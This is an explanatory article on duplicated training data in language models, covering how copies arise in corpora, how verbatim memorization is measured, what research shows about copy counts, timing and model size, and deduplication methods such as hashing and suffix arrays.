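# How duplicated training data affects memorization, leakage and generalization in AI models

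## What duplicated training data is and how memorization is measured

Duplicated training data is text that occurs more than once in the collection from which a language model learns. Almost every large collection contains some, such as licence notices at the foot of web pages, agency news stories that appear on many sites, and books that several libraries have scanned. A model is far more likely to memorize a passage word for word if the collection contains many copies of it, and it can then reproduce that text, including private details and copyrighted pages. Duplicates also take up training that could have gone to new text, although developers often repeat their best sources on purpose. It is less settled whether repeating an example, rather than varying it, changes how a model generalizes to situations its training never contained. The answers depend on what counts as a copy and what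 counts as memorizing.

### Tokens, epochs and training stages

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and fifty tokens of English make a little under forty words. During training, the model assigns these probabilities at each position in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. One full pass over the dataset is called an epoch. This procedure does not distinguish between learning English and learning one particular English sentence, since both reduce the prediction error.

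To generate text, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token; sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a whole continuation y₁…y_k after a prompt p is the product of the steps:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_k | p, y₁…y_{k−1})

The product of the token probabilities falls quickly with length. If each of fifty tokens has probability 0.9, the model generates the whole string about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60% of the time. To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model must therefore assign a probability close to 1 to almost every token.

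*SoK*, a 2023 review of memorization research by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, lists three stages of training. The first is pretraining on general text such as web pages and books. The second is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with responses. The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a second model, whose scores then guide the first model's training. The last two stages are part of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers have since added midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining, which had no standard definition, as any phase between the two that trains on more specialized data, such as code, mathematics and instructions, still mixed with general text. It is typically shorter than pretraining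 and longer than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a general term for further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, whether to build a product or to run an experiment.

A count of copies means little without the training stage in which they occur, because stages differ greatly in how much data they use. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the Olmo 3 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion to extend the models to long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter version, those stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. A thousand copies of a passage would be a tiny fraction of the pretraining data but could make up much of a small fine-tuning set.

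### Where copies come from

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that crawls the web repeatedly, so a page that is still online at the next crawl enters the archive again. Ettinger and colleagues combined 104 of these crawls. After they filtered out spam, non-English pages and other unsuitable text, 38.7 billion documents remained, and 67% of those were exact copies of others. Removing these copies left 12.8 billion documents, of which 23% were near-copies, such as the same article under a different header.

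Merging datasets also introduces duplicates. *Zyda* (2024), which combined existing open datasets, traced very many duplicates among its physics and mathematics preprints to a second collection of papers with the same origin. It also found large overlaps between corpora derived from Common Crawl. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts printed before 1918, the recurring kinds of duplicates were the same scan uploaded three times and newspaper issues that several digital libraries had catalogued separately. Duplicates made up only 0.225% of that corpus by size.

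Some repetition is deliberate. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten widely used corpora for documents with identical text. They found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile were duplicates, which they attributed to its builders' decision to oversample some sources. About half of RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama, was duplicated. Olmo 3's developers removed copies and then repeated selected text, with the top 5% of web text by quality score appearing up to seven times.

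The best-known counts of duplicates come from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which examined four English datasets: C4, a cleaned web crawl of about 360 million documents; RealNews, 31 million news articles; LM1B, 30 million single sentences of news commentary; and Wiki-40B, 2.9 million Wikipedia pages.

| Dataset | Training examples with a near-duplicate | Tokens inside a repeated 50-token string |
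| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The duplicates counted in C4 and RealNews are those that remained after the datasets' builders had tried to remove them. The datasets also rank differently in each column. LM1B drops to last place in the second because 90% of its entries are shorter than fifty tokens and so could not contain a match of that length.

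The amount of copying varies widely, which the averages don't show. Of the groups of near-duplicates in C4, 1.8 million are single pairs, while 280 have more than 5,000 members and one has 250,933. The most repeated exact string is 61 words of filler about wedding designs, which includes the words "brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied in real". It occurs 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in the validation set, the portion that C4's builders held back for testing.

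This distribution stays uneven after duplicate documents are removed, because much of the repeated text is in documents that otherwise differ. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a corpus into lines after whole-document duplicates had been removed. They replaced numbers with placeholders before counting, so lines that differed only in dates or prices counted as the same line. Lines that occurred once made up 54.2% of the text, lines with two to four copies 21.8%, and lines with more than twenty copies 11.1%. The most repeated lines were mainly page templates, navigation menus, copyright and licence statements, and advertisements. Ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposts and text shared between versions of a document were among the lines with few copies. The most repeated text is therefore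 mostly text that a model could recite without harm, and sensitive or valuable passages are more likely to be among the text with two or three copies.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate matches another passage character for character. A near-duplicate differs in a small share of its words. Lee and colleagues give the example of two C4 pages that advertise flights in the same sentences, one from Canada to Switzerland and the other from the USA to Croatia. The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which splits each document into overlapping strings of, say, five words and divides the number of distinct strings the two share by the number that appear in either. In a hundred-word text, changing one word alters five of the 96 strings and lowers the index to about 0.90. Changing just three scattered words lowers it to 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.8 that *Wieszcz-XIX*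 uses. Other studies use different cut-offs or similarity measures, so their percentages of near-duplicates are only loosely comparable.

A semantic duplicate conveys the same content in different words. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) points out that any test that looks for shared strings of words misses paraphrases and translations, and that comparing the meanings of documents directly takes too much computation across trillions of tokens. Such tests can even miss two editions of the same book. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that a clean transcription and a machine-read scan in old spelling share few tokens.

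Partial counts suggest that word matching misses a large share of duplicates. In the mathematics and physics portion of *CuraWeb* (2026), a web dataset, a search by meaning found 682,400 duplicates that word matching had missed, bringing the total to 1.65 million duplicates. The share missed may also depend on the size of the corpus. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) describes an experiment on 190 million educational web pages, each converted into a vector that represents its content. As the sample grew, each page became more similar to its nearest neighbour. This similarity followed a steady trend until the sample reached about 10 million pages, then rose much faster. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

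### Exposure count

A passage's exposure count is the number of times a model trains on it, calculated as the number of copies in the dataset multiplied by the number of epochs. A passage that appears in three documents has an exposure count of 12 after four epochs, and so does a passage in a single document after twelve epochs. Lee and colleagues trained their models on C4 for about two epochs, so the wedding text had up to 122,000 exposures. The true figure was probably lower, because they used random excerpts from longer documents. Undetected near-duplicates raise the count unintentionally, which is why the *Wieszcz-XIX* builders describe them as inflating the effective number of epochs. The count leaves out the order and spacing of exposures, and whether the surrounding text was the same each time.

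### What counts as memorized

Researchers have no agreed definition of memorization. They do have several tests, and each leaves something out.

The simplest way to measure memorization is to let the model write without a prompt and look for its output in the training data. Lee and colleagues generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They counted a token as memorized if it fell within a string of at least fifty tokens that occurs verbatim in the training set. By that standard, 1.9% of tokens were memorized after one epoch and 1.6% after two. This method doesn't test whether the model memorized a particular document, and it misses passages that the model would complete accurately when prompted but rarely starts by itself.

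Most studies test for memorization by giving the model the first k tokens of a training passage and checking whether greedy decoding returns the rest exactly. The most common choice is a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, though others use 32 and 32, or prompts of up to 500 tokens. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls a passage that passes this test "k-extractable", while Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, call it "k-discoverable" and keep "extractable" for text that an outsider could draw out without the training data. The distinction matters for leakage because a tester who supplies the prefix already has part of the passage. Requiring an exact match also excludes passages that differ from the original by as little as a comma. Satvaty and colleagues cite work in which accepting close matches doubled the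 measured amount of memorization.

A single greedy attempt has another weakness, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show with one passage and the model Pythia 12B. Given the first fifty tokens, greedy decoding got the next 36 right. At the 37th the correct token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding took another and never returned to the passage. The standard test records a failure. Yet with random sampling from the forty likeliest tokens at each step, the entire continuation had a 16.2% chance of appearing on any one try. Hayes and colleagues propose reporting that chance instead. If a continuation has probability q on one try, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

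1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.162, seventeen tries are enough for a 95% chance of producing the passage at least once. Measuring q takes little compute, because one pass of the model over the known passage gives it directly.

A model may assign high probability to text it hasn't memorized, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. For fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single later passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. Matches of only a dozen words are therefore weak evidence of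 memorization.

The same comparison shows that a model can memorize text it is unlikely to reproduce. To measure how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author to set a threshold at the highest probability the model could be expected to give unseen prose. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would have a 95% chance of producing verbatim within 100,000 tries. A passage right at the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for the same chance. Cooper and colleagues would reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both above the threshold and obtainable in a realistic number of attempts.

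Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) are more critical of the prefix test in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. Their test counts a continuation as memorized only if it is much more probable after its own prefix than after other prefixes drawn at random from the training data. For the largest Llama and OPT models they tried, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels memorized failed this one and looked like common text. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero baseline that Cooper and colleagues found at fifty tokens. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because a licence clause that follows thousands of different openings counts as common under Tiwari and colleagues' test, even if the model learned it from those copies. They also checked their measure against retrained models on only 50 passages, with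 a small model, so the range is better treated as a sign that the usual test may overcount memorization than as an estimate of how often it does.

The retraining they used as a check is the most direct test of all. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a text's counterfactual memorization as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

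where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. They trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, every one on a random quarter of the documents, and compared those that had received a given text with those that had not. An unusual press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Formulaic notices about stock options, of which the data held many versions, scored about 0.04.

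This measure works poorly for studying duplicates. Among texts with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), because the models trained "without" a text had usually seen a copy of it. If each model is trained on a random quarter of the data and a text has ten other copies, 94% of the models that lack the original will have seen at least one of those copies. A model can therefore recite a text perfectly even though the text has a low score. The measure also requires training hundreds of versions of a model, which nobody does for frontier models because of the cost.

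Deleting a text and retraining a model doesn't always stop the model from completing that text. In experiments that Liu presents, researchers removed every sequence that a model had completed verbatim, then retrained from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. When they also removed anything that shared short strings with those sequences, this fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates and ordinary generalization accounted for the remaining completions.

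### Passages, facts and behaviours

All of these tests measure memorization of wording. Hartmann and colleagues also apply the term to facts, ideas, writing styles and even the goals that post-training is meant to instil. They define it roughly as learning with little generalization, and concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorization and generalization. The evidence needed to show memorization depends on what is thought to be memorized.

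A model can disclose a fact from its training data without repeating the original wording. In an example from Satvaty and colleagues, the training data contain the sentence "John Smith's phone number is 012345678", and the model includes the number in a story about calling John Smith. A test that looks for matching wording would miss this, so testers must ask for the fact in new words to show that a model has it. A correct answer also may not come from memory. If one document says that A is a student of B and another says that B is a professor at university X, a capable model can work out where A studies, though no document mentions it. Showing that a fact came from a given document therefore requires a comparison with a model trained without that document.

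Learning a behaviour differs even more from memorizing wording than learning a fact does. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on 500 transcripts in which it admits mistakes in computer code. If the model can then complete a transcript from its opening lines, it has memorized a passage. If it says, when asked, that assistants of its kind admit their mistakes, it knows a fact. If it admits a mistake in medical advice, a subject that none of the transcripts covers, the behaviour has generalized. Any of these can happen without the others. Extra copies of the transcripts could make the model more likely to complete them without changing how often it admits mistakes in medical advice, and a prefix test would not reveal the difference.

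## How repeated copies become verbatim memorization

A model seldom learns to reproduce a passage verbatim from a single copy. Each copy makes the passage's tokens somewhat more probable, and training on other text then reverses part of that increase. The next copy adds to what remains. The number of copies needed for memorization therefore depends on how far apart they appear in training, as well as on the text itself.

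### Gains that build up and fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process one training step at a time, where each step adjusts the model's parameters once using a batch of texts. They resumed pretraining a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, and inserted short passages of invented facts, such as an account of a government on Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. After every exposure, the model gave phrases from the passage a sharply higher probability. The probability peaked some steps later, because the training algorithm carries part of each adjustment into later steps. It then fell as the model trained on ordinary text, but stayed above its level before the exposure, so the next copy started from a higher level. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer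 All*, found the same spike and decline for whole batches of ordinary training data.

The forgetting slows with time. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the share of the gain that survived fell by about the same amount each time the number of later steps doubled. They extended that trend to the point where no gain was left to estimate the longest gap between copies at which gains can still add up. They call this gap the learnability threshold. If copies are further apart, the model loses each gain before the next copy arrives, however long training lasts. The threshold is extrapolated from averages and probably varies a good deal between texts.

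Training on other text weakens a model's memory of some passages more than others. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and snapshots of the parameters from throughout training. For each passage, they calculated which direction of change in the parameters would make it more probable, and compared this with the direction in which other training text was pushing them. For memorized passages with more than five copies, the two directions were increasingly opposed. Other text kept weakening what the model had learned, and further copies restored it. For memorized passages with five copies or fewer, other text had almost no effect either way, which may be why so few copies were enough.

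Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent passages need their copies because other text overwrites them. But the overwriting may be a result of memorization rather than the reason the copies were needed. Passages that the model failed to memorize showed no such effect, even though half of them also had more than five copies. The evidence is also thin, since the study used 32 passages of each kind and simulated training steps instead of the original ones.

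### Why small gains per token matter so much

Since the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, a modest gain on every token produces a very large gain for the passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.70. Training on each copy raises that probability by 5% of its value, and training on other text then reverses three fifths of that increase, leaving a lasting gain of 2% per copy.

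| Stage | Probability of each token | Chance of the whole passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first copy | 0.70 | 1 in 56 million |
| Just after the first copy | 0.735 | 1 in 4.8 million |
| After some forgetting | 0.714 | 1 in 21 million |
| After five copies and forgetting | 0.773 | 1 in 390,000 |
| After ten copies and forgetting | 0.853 | 1 in 2,800 |
| After fifteen copies and forgetting | 0.942 | 1 in 20 |

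Between the first copy and the tenth, the probability of each token rises by about a fifth, while the probability of the whole passage rises more than 7,000-fold. The growth must then level off, because no probability can exceed 1. After fifteen copies, the passage's probability can rise only another 20-fold before perfect recitation is certain.

The same arithmetic makes test results depend on passage length. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. That requires a geometric mean probability of 80.6% per token for a 32-token passage and 87.1% for a 50-token passage, so a model that averages 85% would pass the test at 32 tokens but fail it at 50.

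Strict tests can also make memorization look more sudden than it is. By step 10,000, early in training, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize. Yet halfway through training, it could complete only about half of those passages without an error. When Eichin and colleagues re-tested passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, 10% to 20% failed, probably because tiny numerical differences between computers had changed a few tokens.

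### The first copy-count curves

In 2022, two teams measured how memorization grows with the number of copies, and their curves have different shapes. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text without a prompt from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They counted how often 100-character strings from the training data reappeared, and scaled the counts to an output as large as the training set. A string with ten copies in the data appeared, on average, about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. The relationship is superlinear, since a proportional one would have given a ratio of ten. However, the models produced strings far less often than the strings occurred in the training data, and almost never produced those with a single copy.

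In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied the prefix test to the GPT-Neo family, whose largest model has 6 billion parameters. They required an exact 50-token continuation and drew about 1,000 passages for each range of copy counts from 2 to 900. The share of passages that the models completed grew log-linearly with the number of copies, meaning that each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. Model size and prompt length had similar effects. Ten times the parameters added 19 percentage points, and the largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

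Carlini and colleagues chose many heavily duplicated passages, so these percentages do not describe the training data as a whole. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training set. To see how much of the text was easy to guess, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

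The two curves do not conflict, because they measure different quantities. When a model writes freely, the expected number of times that a passage appears is

attempts × P(the model writes the opening) × P(the model writes the rest after that opening)

More copies make a model more likely both to generate a passage's opening and to continue it correctly, and the two gains multiply. Kandpal and colleagues also averaged over all strings with a given number of copies, so a few strings that the model generated often could raise the average a lot. Carlini and colleagues supplied the opening and recorded only whether the model reproduced the rest. Their total doesn't change if a passage becomes a hundred times more likely but is still too unlikely for greedy decoding to produce, or if the model already reproduces the passage.

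A log-linear curve arises if passages vary widely in how many copies they need to be memorized. Suppose a third of all passages need up to 10 copies, a third between 10 and 100, and a third between 100 and 1,000. The model will then complete a third of the passages with 10 copies, two thirds of those with 100, and all of those with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in copies adds 33 percentage points to the share completed, even though the probability the model assigns to an individual passage may have grown by a factor of thousands.

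### What natural copy counts cannot separate

Studies of natural corpora show which passages a model reproduces and how that risk varies across real data. They do not show how one more copy of a passage would have changed that risk, because frequently copied text differs from rarely copied text in other ways. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with T5, a family of models trained to fill in deleted words. These models memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Most passages in the less-copied group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

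Kandpal and colleagues' results contain a similar discrepancy. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the number of times a string appeared in the output. Strings with ten times as many copies appeared 1,000 times as often, which implies that doubling the copies would multiply the output by about eight, even though both changes double the number of exposures. Differences between the texts may explain part of the gap, since extra epochs repeat the same strings, whereas the curve for copies compares different strings. The strings with more copies may also have had more near-duplicates, which an exact count leaves out.

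To isolate the effect of copying, researchers have to set the number of copies themselves. They insert passages that the corpus does not otherwise contain, choose at random how many copies each gets, and compare the results with those for passages they left out. Because the assignment is random, passages with 64 copies are, on average, no simpler or more common in style than those with one. This method is expensive because it requires training a model for the purpose.

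### The Hubble models and other insertion experiments

In the largest such experiment, *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each model with and without inserted texts, which included book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and questions from standard tests. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some small datasets used fewer levels. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models trained on them did as well on general tests as the models trained without them.

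On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with copy count in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. A passage with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger, so the model trains on five times as much other text between copies. This fits the pattern of gains and forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus, in addition to removing duplicates. However, dilution only helps if the added text is new, and crawling the same websites again also adds copies.

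Timing had an even clearer effect. In six further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, even though they were four times as close together as in the standard run. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread evenly. Memorization of early copies therefore fades if no more follow, but someone with access to an earlier version of the model could still find them there.

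Text seen late in training is easier to memorize for two reasons besides having less time to fade. Developers usually make smaller parameter updates towards the end of training, which Chang and colleagues found slows forgetting. More fully trained models also memorize longer strings from the same exposures. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) showed this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by inserting new passages into the training of Pythia models at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single exposure raised log probabilities by about as much late in training as early on. Both results can hold because a better model already gives ordinary prose a higher probability, so it needs a smaller increase before it can recite the text. Midtraining is therefore a risky stage for sensitive material, since it comes late and often repeats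 selected sources.

Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage. Wei and colleagues could detect memorization at lower copy counts in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, and Chang and colleagues measured a larger gain per exposure at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest illustration. The researchers mixed long excerpts from out-of-copyright books into 83 billion tokens of training data, with 500 excerpts at each copy count, and prompted the models with the first 50 tokens. The table gives the longest error-free continuation for any excerpt and the number of excerpts that reached that length.

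| Copies | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | none of 50 tokens or more | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With 128 copies, the larger model reproduced half of the excerpts verbatim for 8,000 tokens, about two or three chapters of a short novel. Neither model reproduced even 50 tokens when there were fewer than eight copies.

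Copies can affect a model even where such a table shows a zero. For Wikipedia passages in the Hubble data, four copies measurably reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction error, but exact recitation did not rise until 16 copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk, who ran ten insertion experiments within the training of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, found that four copies of a benchmark question also had an effect, raising accuracy by about one percentage point over questions the model had not trained on. With 144 copies, the gain was 19 points.

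Batch size also affects memorization, in two opposing ways. In a larger batch, each passage has less influence on the adjustment to the model, so the model learns less from a single exposure. But larger batches also mean fewer adjustments for the same amount of text, and Chang and colleagues found that gains then last longer. The second effect seems to be stronger for passages with many copies. Xu and colleagues trained with batches of 0.5 million to 2 million tokens and found that larger batches led to more recitation, mostly for passages with more than 32 copies.

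The curve also depends on whether every copy presents the passage in the same way. Developers often train models to fill in a missing middle, especially for writing code, by moving a random part of a document to the end. von Arx and Dieudonné trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with the text in its ordinary order and one with it rearranged this way, and gave book excerpts 1 to 128 exposures. In ordinary training, extraction rose quickly and then levelled off, much as Carlini and colleagues' curve would suggest. With rearranged text, it stayed low at first and then rose roughly in a straight line, overtaking ordinary training at 128 exposures. Each copy was split differently, so the model was trained on the same words in different contexts. This spread its gains over many partial reconstructions instead of one long continuation.

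### Predictable and improbable text

The number of copies does not measure how hard a passage's wording is to learn. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the models generally memorized longer stretches of natural text than of the same text with its tokens shuffled. This contradicts the idea that strange wording is easier to memorize because it is distinctive. A model that knows English already gives many of the tokens in natural prose a high probability, so it has less to learn. Huang and colleagues also found that only some of the tokens in a memorized passage depended on the prompt that triggered it. The model produced the rest as it would any plausible continuation.

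Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted artificial strings into training data and measured how easily a tester could tell that a string had been there, not whether the model could recite it. Strings made of rare tokens left the strongest trace, ahead of strings that a model had written and strings of random tokens, which looks like the opposite of the previous result. But predictions of improbable text have more room to improve, and Huang and colleagues likewise found that prediction error fell faster on shuffled text than on natural text. Even after a large improvement, the model's predictions can remain far from the near-certainty that recitation requires. Rare strings such as identity numbers may therefore be easy to detect at copy counts too low for a model to recite them.

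The evidence on redundancy, meaning how much of a text can be cut without losing its sense, is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Frequency* that about 79% of the passages Pythia models had memorized were low in redundancy, yet they conclude at the end of their abstract that more redundant text is more memorable. Their data are also correlational, so they could not show whether redundancy affects memorization even if the direction were clear. A text's fame appears to have little effect on memorization, at least in small models. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books at the same rates and found no noticeable difference in memorization in the 1-billion-parameter model and only a slight one in the larger model.

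### Position in the context window

A model processes text in stretches of limited length, called context windows. In Xu and colleagues' models, recitation depended heavily on where in the window a passage had stood during training. Prompts from the very beginning of a window worked best, and recall fell sharply if the prompt started even 50 or 100 tokens later. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts extract more. In Xu and colleagues' models, extra length did help for prompts taken from further into the window, but at the beginning short prompts were enough, and longer ones reduced recall in the smaller models.

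They then moved the repeated text deeper by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each stretch with excerpts that changed from copy to copy. After 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model's output overlapped with the moved text no more than unrelated passages overlap by chance. Without the move, the model reproduced more than 96% of the next 500 tokens in order. General performance did not decline.

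The model still learned a good deal about the moved text, though not enough to recite it. Across those 500 tokens, the average probability per token (again a geometric mean) was roughly 1% after a single copy and about 28% after 128 copies. At 28%, a 50-token recitation is practically impossible. For text at the beginning of the window, the average was about 99%. The prompts came only from the repeated part, so the test doesn't show whether the model would do better with the passage at its original depth, behind 4,000 tokens of other text.

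Position could help explain why a model memorizes one passage more readily than another with the same number of copies. A news story that always opens its page gives the model the same starting point each time, while a quotation in the middle of different articles follows different text in each one.

### Passages memorized after one exposure

Models can reproduce some passages word for word even when those passages seem to occur only once in the training data. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had apparently memorized, the 6% that occurred less than once in 5 million training examples. Just over half followed a template, with the variable details already in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of other text that an exact count had missed because they differed in spacing, punctuation or a few words. The rest followed a pattern, such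 as an ordered list of numbers, or combined common phrases. In some cases, a snapshot of the model saved before it trained on the passage could already produce it. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted altered versions of passages into the training data while keeping the exact wording out, and the model still completed 74.4% of the originals.

To test the effect of a single exposure, Huang and colleagues inserted a new passage once into the training of a Pythia model and checked every ten steps how much of it the model could recite. The best average, reached 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, was 12 tokens for natural text and 5 for shuffled text. The test used batches of 128 sequences; the batches of 1,024 used in the original training would have weakened the effect. They conclude that models smaller than the one they tested are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

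That conclusion may not extend to the largest current models, which have many times more parameters and probably gain more from each exposure. A single copy can also still have an effect. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

If the text and the model matter as much as the number of copies, it should be possible to predict which passages a model will memorize. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) predicted which passages models would memorize during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources, including emails, chats, books and code. They counted a sequence as memorized if the fine-tuned model passed the usual 50-token prefix test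 on it and the original model did not. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized 0.015% of sequences from general web text and 4.6% of those from emails.

They then trained a classifier to recognize the memorized sequences using only measurements on the original model. These included how well the text compresses, how improbable the model finds it, and how much the prediction error falls after one trial adjustment. After they filtered duplicates out of the classifier's data, it ranked a random memorized sequence above a random unmemorized one 90% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the source. Ranking by compressibility alone succeeded only 60% to 78% of the time, which is further reason to doubt that redundancy explains much by itself.

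The features describe several routes to memorization. Some sequences were already probable before fine-tuning and needed only a small further increase in probability. Others started out improbable but became much more probable after a single adjustment. The hardest to predict were those that started out improbable and whose probability rose slowly.

The most useful result for a developer is how little web text needs checking. In a fresh sample of general web text, the 1% of sequences that the classifier rated riskiest contained about 95% of those that the Pythia model went on to memorize. For chats, the top 1% contained only 7%. Memorization was so much more common in chats that the top 1% could not have included most of the cases, and the measurements were also worse at distinguishing memorized sequences from the rest. Copy counts helped most with chats, where they and compressibility together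 raised the ranking accuracy to about 95%. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the amount of duplicated and templated text in conversations.

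## How duplicates are found and removed, and what remains

Developers can reduce a passage's exposure count by deleting its extra copies before training. The main obstacle is the size of the data. Comparing every pair of documents in a collection of a billion would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so every practical method uses a shortcut. Each shortcut misses some kinds of copies, and a model can still memorize text from those that remain.

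### Hashing whole documents

The simplest method gives each document a hash, a short number that a fixed formula derives from the text. Identical documents always have the same hash and different documents almost never do, so software can keep a list of hashes and discard any document whose hash is already on it. A Bloom filter stores this list in very little memory, but it occasionally flags a new document as a repeat. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text, notes that hashing whole documents is efficient but cannot detect partial copies or near-duplicates. For example, two copies of a page that differ only in the footer date will have different hashes.

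Hashing smaller pieces doesn't fully solve the problem. The builders of RealNews hashed the first 100 characters of each article, but Lee and colleagues still found many near-duplicates. News sites often run the same agency story with different openings. In one pair from LM1B, one version began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)", and the rest was identical. The two openings have different hashes, so a filter that hashes only the opening keeps both versions.

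### Suffix arrays for repeated passages

Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find repeated passages anywhere in a document. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from a given position to the end. They joined all the documents into one long sequence, sorted its suffixes alphabetically and stored their starting positions. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, which start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3.

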